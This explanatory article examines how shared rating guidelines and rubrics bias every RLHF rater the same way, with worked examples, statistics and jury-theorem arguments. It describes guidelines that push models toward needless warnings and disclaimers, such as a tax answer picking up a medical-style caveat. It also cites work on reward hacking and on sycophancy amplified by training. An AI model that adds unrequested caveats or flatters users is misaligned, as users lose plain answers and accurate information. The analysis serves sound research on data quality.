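# How shared annotation guidelines and rubrics bias all raters in the same direction

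## What do rating guidelines contain, and how do they shape a trained model?

Rating guidelines are the written instructions that AI developers give to raters, the people who judge a language model's answers. A language model is a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them to train the model further, which makes it give more answers of the sort that raters approved. Most raters are contractors or volunteers who never meet, and without shared guidelines each would apply their own idea of a good answer. But if the guidelines ask for too much caution, every rater who follows them will favour answers that are too cautious, and comparing the raters with one another will not reveal the problem.

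Few rating guidelines are public. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert notes that developers and the firms that supply raters agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders don't normally see. OpenAI released the full instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. Some research projects have also published their guidelines. The most useful for a close reading is OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort by the non-profit LAION to build an open chatbot, because its guidelines, ratings and models are all public.

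### From one pair of answers to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Answer A is one sentence: most adults can, if they keep to the dose on each packet. Answer B opens with the same sentence and continues for four paragraphs, with lists of side effects and of people who should avoid ibuprofen, a reminder that a language model can be wrong, and advice to see a doctor before taking either drug. A rater has to pick one. Under the guidelines, raters must mark down answers that lack adequate warnings, so the rater picks B. The two answers and the label marking B as the winner form a preference pair.

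The pair then goes into a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded multiple preference pairs.

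Those pairs trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The gap between two numbers stands for the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

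Training fits the reward model only to the raters' choices, not to the guidelines, so any feature of the text that predicts those choices can raise the score. If answers like B keep winning, the warning about side effects, the advice to see a doctor, or sheer length may raise it, regardless of which the raters had in mind. More generally, Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's own culture into one number.

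The last step uses no raters. The model answers tens of thousands of further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting point. Through this process, a rater's choice between answers about painkillers can lead the model to add a disclaimer to an answer about tax law.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT was aligned in part to their own preferences, because they had written the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They asked for more study of how different instructions change the data and, through it, the model. Lambert still describes the path from written specification to data to model behaviour as largely unaudited.

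### The parts of a guideline

InstructGPT's instructions begin by defining helpful, truthful and harmless answers. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless answer does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Examples of good behaviour follow each definition. For instance, an answer should ask for clarification if the request is too confusing, and it should not ramble. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise rather than call the matter unclear.

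Since the three qualities can conflict, the document ranks them. Helpfulness came first when raters labeled InstructGPT's training data, but the version for the final evaluations usually puts truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters may still prefer an answer that is slightly less truthful or harmless if it is much more helpful and the task is outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. As a rule of thumb for borderline cases, raters choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

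A longer and more recent example is the guideline used for an NVIDIA dataset, reprinted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then choose between two answers using a numbered list of priorities. The format rules favour answers that paragraphs, lists or tables make easier to read, and ties are broken by a slight preference for the shorter answer. In one of the guideline's worked examples, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer has the right team but the wrong date and city, and the other has the right date and city but the wrong team. Raters should rank the first higher despite its two mistakes, because the user wanted to know the team.

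Some guidelines are much less detailed. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) are about a page long and define "helpful" as whatever answer the rater personally finds more useful. Anthropic gave raters even more freedom in 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping that the wisdom of the crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Later, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* announced a public document that the company intended to use as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF. Its defaults include expressing uncertainty and being "thorough but efficient". By March 2026, OpenAI was calling the document its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

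### How a rubric differs

Guidelines usually cover a whole project and leave the rater to form an overall judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the score is calculated from the results on each one. For *RubricBench* (2026), human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction, without seeing the answers that the items would be used to judge. Some items came directly from the instruction and others from its context. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the instruction doesn't ask for them.

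A rubric usually assigns each criterion a weight. The rater gives an answer a 1 or a 0 on each criterion, then combines these marks with the weights into a normalized score, according to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 7 points out of 10. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each criterion either adds or subtracts points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The rater may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that scores answers under written instructions.

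Rubric scores for two answers to the same prompt show which answer wins, but a preference alone does not show which criteria decided it. A rubric therefore makes a bias easier to trace, in principle to a single line of the rubric. Raters still share the bias just as much, because they all use the same rubric.

### OpenAssistant's guidelines

Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. LAION has since ended the project, but its instructions remain online. LAION's *Guidelines* cover everyone who took part, including the volunteers who wrote answers in the assistant's role and those who ranked them. The section on ranking tells volunteers to:

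- judge an answer by how well it follows the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first;
- penalize answers that lack adequate warnings or caveats;
- penalize answers that are hard to read for want of formatting or capital letters, or because of other errors;
- penalize answers in which superfluous details obscure the requested information and make up a large part of the message;
- place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer and above an incorrect one;
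- disregard personal beliefs and the length of the answer.

Each of these is reasonable taken alone. The rule on ignorance even sets a decent incentive: if the three places were evenly spaced, a model would gain by answering only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. (A ranking does not fix the spacing, so the real threshold depends on the pairs that the reward model learns from.)

Rules can conflict, as they do in the painkiller example. The rule on warnings favours answer B. Under stricter rules elsewhere in the document, answers on medicine, law or chemistry should also mention the dangers, admit that a language model can be wrong, and tell the user not to act without a professional's opinion. Answer A does almost none of this. But the rule on superfluous detail favours A, because the user asked a yes-or-no question and B adds four paragraphs. The document does not rank one rule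 above the other, and readers have to decide for themselves what counts as "adequate" or "superfluous".

The guidelines favor B more than they first appear to. The first rule applies whenever a warning is missing. The second applies only if the extra material takes up much of the message and also obscures the information, but B gave its answer in the first sentence. The guidelines also forbid choosing A simply because it is short. A volunteer who reads them carefully will therefore probably choose B, while one who skims them might choose either. As a result, careful raters will agree with each other more than careless ones, whether or not B is the better answer.

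The same question would be handled differently under other guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has its raters flag and skip prompts that ask for medical advice, so the pair would never enter the dataset. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions would allow the question but class it as high-stakes, so raters could not prefer a slightly less safe response for being much more helpful.

Kilcher and colleagues observed that the trained OpenAssistant models' outputs were highly consistent with the project's guidelines, but they gave no figure for this. The volunteers who wrote the training answers had also worked from the guidelines, so the models may have learned to follow them as much from imitating those answers as from the rankings.

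### How one text misleads every rater

Several volunteers ranked each set of OpenAssistant answers, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method that adopts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict them. Voting works well when raters err in different ways. For example, one volunteer may dislike bullet points, while another is tired and misreads a sentence. These errors are independent, meaning that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. Some favour answer A and others favour answer B, so averaging the ratings reduces their effect.

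A common-mode error is one that all raters make in the same direction because they share its cause. If the rule on warnings leads every rater to choose B, and B is the worse answer, the vote will be B however many raters take part, because adding raters reduces only the independent part of the variance. Giving each pair to a single rater, as was done for most of InstructGPT's pairs, doesn't help either, because the reward model then averages across the whole dataset and the shared bias remains.

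A document can cause such errors through what it stresses, what it omits, its examples and its order of priorities.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* provides weak evidence that raters focus on what their guidelines emphasize. Its guidelines for programming tasks drew raters' attention to whether answers had enough comments to make the code understandable. When raters explained their choices, 38.0% of the explanations for code contained words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The paper gives the guideline wording as the likely reason, but the prompts also differed, and a rater who mentions length may be praising brevity.

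Omissions in guidelines are harder to notice. OpenAssistant's ranking section penalizes a missing warning but not a needless one, unless it is long enough to count as superfluous detail. Rubrics tend to be lopsided in a similar way. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzed, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something and 8.6% was for avoiding a fault.

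Raters can learn more from an example than its writer intended. Two of the examples under "truthful" in InstructGPT's instructions concern false claims that Hillary Clinton had been in prison, and in one of them the right response is a firm correction. A rater may learn the intended lesson about false premises, or may conclude that a firm answer is always better than a doubtful one. Because all raters read the same example, they could all make the same mistake.

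The order of priorities in a guideline can affect ratings even where the guideline tries to be neutral. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tells raters that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their choice. However, an answer too short to include something important loses marks for correctness, while one padded with irrelevant detail loses them for clarity, which is a lower priority. Raters who apply the order literally will therefore penalize omissions before padding, and the tie-breaker favoring the shorter answer comes too late to affect their choice. Equal weights in a rubric also set priorities. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor criteria can then jointly outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria credit the same property repeatedly. For example, if factual correctness, headings, a friendly tone and a closing summary are worth one point each,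 a wrong answer with the other three features beats a correct answer without them by 3 points to 1.

Such an error can spread beyond one project. Lambert's one-page instructions from 2023 derive in part from InstructGPT's, so the same phrase can influence two datasets even if no rater worked on both. Freeing raters from detailed definitions, as Anthropic did, removes one common cause of bias but leaves any tastes the raters share. The software can be another common cause. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked volunteers to keep their answers concise, but the page where they typed them displayed a progress bar meant to encourage longer ones.

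## When does a bias shared by all raters count as an error?

Developers write guidelines to make raters judge alike, so a tendency that all raters share may just mean that the guidelines worked. It is an error only relative to a target, the judgment that the developers want the ratings to capture. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer a long answer about painkillers to a one-sentence answer. The developers who wrote the guidelines would prefer it just as often, but only 40 of 100 users would. The ratings have no bias if the target is the developers' judgment, but they are 50 percentage points off if the target is the users' judgment.

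### Intended shifts, side effects and unwelcome standards

Some shared shifts are intended. If the guideline writers want warnings in medical answers, and raters who used to ignore warnings start to reward them, the guidelines have worked.

Others are side effects. Even when every rater follows the instructions, the same rule might lead them to favour cautious answers about train times or pasta, which its writers never wanted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a side effect at Anthropic. To collect data on harmlessness, the company asked raters to provoke its models into harmful answers and, at each step, to choose the more harmful of two. This let raters explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers came to believe that the method made it difficult to train a model that was both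 helpful and harmless. They advised others to have raters mostly choose the better answer.

Sometimes raters apply exactly the standard the guideline writers wanted, and users dislike the resulting answers. People who ask about painkillers may find four paragraphs of warnings useless, while the guideline writers consider them essential. The users could be wrong, since someone may prefer an answer without the ibuprofen warning and be worse off for not reading it. Their dislike doesn't prove that the guidelines are mistaken, but somebody has to decide whose judgment the ratings should match.

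Developers often check raters' work by labeling some items themselves and comparing the labels. This can catch a side effect of the guidelines, such as the needless caution about pasta, because the developers' own labels won't show it. The comparison misses a standard that only users dislike, because the developers and raters will agree. Screening raters for agreement with developers can make this worse. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that OpenAI turned away some InstructGPT applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and some of those people may have judged more as users would.

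The same paper argues that the right target depends on the question. Whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug is a matter of fact, and raters provide evidence about it. Whether a model should sound excited or neutral is largely the developer's choice, and raters extend the developer's judgment to new cases. Whether a model should take a position on a disputed election is a question for the public, and raters would need to be a representative sample of that public with some authority to decide. One pair of answers can raise all three kinds of question, so the paper recommends collecting separate ratings for each.

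### One standard or many opinions

A project can also choose not to give raters a common standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard from the guidelines, whatever they personally think. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs labels like these. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views, as in a survey, and disagreement between them is part of the result. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets on subjective questions follow neither approach properly, so the labels reflect neither what people think nor one consistent standard.

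To illustrate the difference, the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and was given a link to detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but was given only a short definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

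| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The figures imply that one label was much more common than the other, so two raters would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance, and the 73.9% agreement is not far above that.

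Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, while a short definition had no measurable effect. Two features of the design may have widened the gap. The researchers chose only posts that had split earlier raters two to one, and guidelines have less room to raise agreement on ordinary posts. They also told the detailed-guidelines group, but not the short-definition group, to judge objectively and disregard their feelings, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference.

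High agreement among raters doesn't make their shared standard a good one. In descriptive annotation, agreement isn't even a goal. Röttger and colleagues point out that low agreement there may reflect real differences of opinion or carelessness, and that the agreement score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Two projects that left the judgment to raters

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is an example of the descriptive approach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons, collected in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters had no external rubric to follow. The instructions told them to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", to ignore what the company or other people might value, and to avoid the influence of news and social media.

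The raters still had a lot in common. Everyone completed ten training tasks, some of which tested attention. In one, only one answer is the essay the user asked for, and the others are about a cruise, a recipe and a joke, so the right choice doesn't depend on opinion. But auditors also graded the reasons raters gave for their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks. Raters had to write their reasons in English, whichever language they were rating. This could favour people whose preferences are easy to put into words, although the instructions do not mention any preferred kind of answer.

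The answers shown to raters also limit which preferences they can express. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, Zhang and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 language models aligned with only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. If all the answers share an outlook, a rater who dislikes it has no alternative to choose. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that represented diverse values.

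Anthropic's loose instructions from 2022 were partly prescriptive. For the helpfulness data, raters chose the "more helpful and honest" of two answers, and Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful and to try to reward only honest answers. Raters still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. No instruction favored broken links, and the one about honesty arguably discouraged them, so raters can share an error that the guidelines did not cause.

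Anthropic's crowd of raters was also small. When the company reviewed its raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and Zhang and colleagues count only 115 raters in the whole dataset. Anthropic chose which raters to keep working with mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, so those raters may well share a taste for sophisticated answers.

Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 test examples, where chance would give 50%. Since the company did not aim to define "helpful" itself, this gap doesn't count as an error by the company's own standard. Part of the gap may also have been independent error. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as it would if training had averaged out some of the raters' individual mistakes.

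### The case for and against detailed guidelines

Without detailed guidelines, raters fall back on their own biases, which can also be shared. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. Targeted instructions reduced this shared error by reducing racial bias in such labels, though they did not eliminate it.

Undefined words cause a different problem. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. A majority vote then combines answers to different questions. Having the same raters label the items again won't reveal this, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

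Training also gives the model some standard even if nobody writes one down. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of long warnings, training pushes the model towards long warnings for everybody. If the developer publishes written guidelines, outsiders can at least read the standard and object to it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds that when raters merely extend the developers' judgment, the developers remain responsible for the result.

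The main objection is that a few authors' tastes replace those of many people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged their own influence on InstructGPT and said they were not claiming that researchers, raters or paying customers were the right source of preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns of elitism and paternalism when a small group decides for everyone. The survey behind Community Alignment found that people's preferences varied widely within every country it covered, so no small team of authors is likely to represent them all.

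Prescriptive ratings also hide disagreement among raters. A rater who disagrees with a rule must still apply it, so the developer can't tell from the labels whether 5% or 60% of raters would have chosen differently. This seems the more serious problem, because the developer loses evidence of whether users are likely to reject the standard.

On balance, detailed guidelines are easiest to defend for factual accuracy and for matters of style that a developer may fairly decide, and hardest to defend for contested values. For those, it is better to ask many people for their own views, though this assumes they have views to report.

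### Do raters have settled preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not reflect a real preference. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries scored answers from language models. The researchers looked for cases where one person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them by hand:

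- 25 were "non-attitudes", where the rater seemed to have no view and gave a score because the task required one;
- 14 were "constructed preferences", which the rater formed on the spot from whatever came to mind;
- 4 suggested that the rater had misread the answer or the task;
- 1 seemed to be a genuine view that the rater had not yet settled.

In one case, a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers suggest the answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

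The 44 pairs are a small sample, and because they include only inconsistent ratings, they can't show how often raters lack a preference. They came from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, of which 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting also depends on their judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might hold about them. But PRISM showed raters several answers at a time, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the answers beside it. A model can also be trained well even if nobody has settled views on greetings.

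A better test is to repeat comparisons without first selecting the inconsistent ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

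There are at least two ways to get 68%, if we treat every choice as simply A or B. People may have a fixed preference in every comparison but report it wrongly one time in five:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Or they may have a fixed preference in only 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 64%:

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

One repetition isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. But in both, the errors are independent and would shrink if enough people rated each pair, so unsettled preferences do not by themselves create a shared bias.

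Raters may be easy to influence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Raters failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some went on to praise the answer they had rejected. Many thus accepted a false account of their own judgment, but this doesn't show that they had no preference. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, and some explanations still matched the original choice.

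Wording can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. A simpler explanation may be that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

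If a change of wording can move one rater this far, a phrase in the guidelines could move many raters together wherever their own views are weak. Their uninstructed opinions are also a poor target in those areas, because those opinions may depend on how someone asks. For the painkiller question, checking whether readers took a safe dose may be better than asking which answer they liked.

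## Why does adding raters not remove an error that comes from the guidelines?

Averaging removes the errors that raters make separately and keeps the ones they make together. The size of what remains follows from a simple model. Suppose raters score answers on a numerical scale, and rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = q_i + g_i + p_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The answer's true quality, $q_i$, is the score it would get under the target. The guideline term $g_i$ is the amount the guidelines add to or subtract from every rater's score. The personal term $p_{ij}$ is the effect of the rater's own taste, and $e_{ij}$ is noise from things like a misread sentence.

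Suppose answer B, the four paragraphs about painkillers, deserves 3.0. The rule on warnings raises every rater's score by 0.4. One rater takes off 0.7 because they dislike long answers and adds 0.2 through a lapse of attention, so their score is 2.9, which is almost right by luck. As more raters join, their tastes and lapses cancel out, but the average settles at 3.4 because every score includes the extra 0.4.

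### What is left after averaging

The guideline term is the same in every rater's score, so it is also the same in their average. The personal terms and the noise behave differently. If they are unrelated between raters and average zero, their variance in the mean of $n$ raters is $n$ times smaller than in one score. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}_i - q_i) = \sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

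where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one term. Only the second part shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose the guideline term has a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers, and the personal term and noise together have one of 1.0. The guidelines then cause a small part of any one rater's error. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls as follows:

| Raters | Typical error | Typical error if $g_i$ were zero |
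|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The guidelines account for little of the error variance with a single rater but nine-tenths of it with a hundred, and the typical error never falls below 0.30, however many raters are added.

The guideline term does harm when it varies from one answer to another, for example when it is higher for answers with warnings than for answers without them. If the guidelines made raters score every answer 0.3 too high, the surplus would cancel in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model would not learn the error.

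Asking the same raters again helps even less than asking new ones. Suppose the independent part of a rater's error combines personal taste, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If one rater scored the same item a hundred times, forgetting each score before giving the next, the average would still have a typical error of 0.68 because the rater's taste would affect every score.

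### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many fully independent raters, each as error-prone as the real ones, would give an equally precise average. This is the effective number of raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two raters' errors. In the example, $r$ is the guideline term's share of the total error variance, 0.09 / 1.09, or about 0.083. Ten raters are then worth 5.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 10.9. However many join, the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 12.

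Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 makes a committee of a thousand worth only about ten independent voters, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it among AI judges. Nine language models from seven developers labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so all nine were equivalent to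 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

The instructions probably did not cause the judges' shared errors, because rewording them barely changed the effective number of judges. Kohli's result shows how much a shared cause of error can reduce the benefit of a panel, but it is not evidence about guidelines. It may also understate the problem, because the judges were scored against the human majority, so any mistake that most of the humans shared counted as correct.

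Agreement between raters cannot reveal a guideline error, because subtracting one rater's score from another's removes the guideline term $g_i$ along with the true quality. Shared errors can even increase measured agreement. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 and is unrelated to the guideline term, the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.50 without guidelines and 0.52 with them. A guideline term that varied as much as quality itself would raise it to 0.67, so worse guidelines would appear to produce more reliable data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that labelling errors can bias research results even when agreement is high. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items but were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. New raters who read the same guidelines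 will also agree with the old ones, so a useful check has to include judgments from people who haven't read the guidelines.

### How a majority vote can enlarge a bias

Averaging at least leaves a shared error at its original size. Majority voting can make it bigger.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and the guidelines lead each rater to choose the longer one 55% of the time. (The 55% is an assumption for the arithmetic, not a measured length bias.) Each rater otherwise decides independently. If the project keeps every label, 55% of them favour length, whether it has nine raters or a thousand. If it keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, the share of pairs won by the longer answer grows with the panel:

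| Raters per pair | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 9 | 62% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Majority voting produces the same label from a 51 to 50 split as from a 101 to 0 split, so it discards the evidence that raters in the first case were nearly indifferent. The reward model then receives a strong preference that hardly any rater had.

Majority voting can also remove a bias when one answer is clearly better. If the guidelines reduce the share of raters who choose the better answer from 70% to 60%, a majority of 101 raters still picks it about 98% of the time. Voting therefore distorts the result most on close pairs, where the guidelines can push the share past one half. Keeping the individual votes or the vote share avoids enlarging the bias but leaves the original five-point bias in place.

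### Jury theorems with common causes

Political theorists have studied this problem for much longer than AI developers, as a question about elections and juries. Condorcet discovered the basic theorem in 1785, and Laplace first proved it formally in 1812. If voters choose between a right and a wrong option, each is right more than half the time, and they err independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would collectively be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

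Dietrich and Spiekermann reject this conclusion because the independence assumption almost never holds. Voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence. In their example, a government polls economists separately about a coming recession, but all of them have read the same misleading figures on bank balance sheets. They build on Krishna Ladha, whose papers in the 1990s showed that such common causes typically correlate votes even when no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared concepts and a shared methodology among these causes, and raters who follow the same guidelines share both.

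The repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Given a particular problem, with its particular evidence and circumstances, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that voters do err independently, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. But $p$ now differs between problems. It is above one half on easy problems and below one half on difficult ones, where the common causes mislead most voters. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches

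$$\Pr\left(p > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(p = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, and is right half the time on those in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarizes the general result as "the group cannot beat the facts". For raters, a difficult problem would be a pair on which the guidelines lead most of them to choose the worse answer. If that happens on 20% of pairs, and most raters choose the better answer on the other 80%, a panel of any size is limited to 80% accuracy.

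More voters can also be worse than one. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that each voter is right 99% of the time on half of all problems, the easy ones, and 49% of the time on the difficult other half. One voter is right on 74% of problems. A very large group is right on only about 50%, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones. Larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if problems where each voter's chance of being right, $p$, is 0.6 are at least as common as problems where it is 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below 0.5. For raters, this would mean that guidelines help by any given amount at least as often as they mislead by that amount. That seems plausible for most guidelines across all prompts, but doubtful for a narrow class of prompts where one bad rule applies, such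 as simple medical questions.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large population with correlated votes can still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Covariance is correlation before scaling, and in the example above it is 0.09 for every pair of raters. Adding raters who read the same document leaves the average at 0.09, so the condition fails. To meet it, the new raters would need different sources of error.

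### What training adds

The reward model turns the raters' bias toward longer answers into a difference in scores. Under the formula that relates scores to choices, a 55% chance of preferring the longer answer corresponds to a score lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the longer answer in these pairs is typically one standard deviation longer, the reward model learns to add about 0.2 to the score for each standard deviation of length.

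The RLHF penalty for departing from the starting model usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Assume that answer lengths follow a normal distribution and that length is the only thing that changes. Moving the mean by $m$ standard deviations, with the spread unchanged, gives a divergence of $m^2/2$. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training maximizes

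$$0.2m - 0.1 \times \frac{m^2}{2}$$

The first term is the reward gained from length and the second is the penalty. The expression peaks at $m = 2$, where the average answer is two standard deviations longer than the starting model's average and longer than about 98% of its answers. If the starting model's answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, the new average would be 360, so a tilt of five percentage points in the ratings would nearly double the length of the answers.

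The shift equals the reward per standard deviation divided by the penalty weight. Doubling the weight to 0.2 would halve the shift, but would also limit every improvement the raters were right to reward. Majority voting would increase the shift. Labels from majorities of nine favour length 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.5 and a shift of five standard deviations. No real distribution of answer lengths would stay normal that far out, so the figure mainly shows how quickly the two effects multiply.

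The same calculation works for any feature that raters favour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply it to raters whose judgment changes under stress, an effect they hypothesise but have not yet observed in RLHF data. If a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This gives that kind of answer a score lead of about 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model's odds of producing it rather than the alternative would be about 3.3 times as high as without the stressed raters. They also emphasise that the shift in the labels is the same size whether or not the raters' remaining errors are correlated, though correlation makes it harder to estimate.

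Real rewards depend on more than length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under ideal training, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with an exponential function of the whole reward among the starting model's answers. A length bias might therefore have no visible effect if long answers also lost points for having more mistakes. It would have its full effect where longer and shorter answers were equally good.

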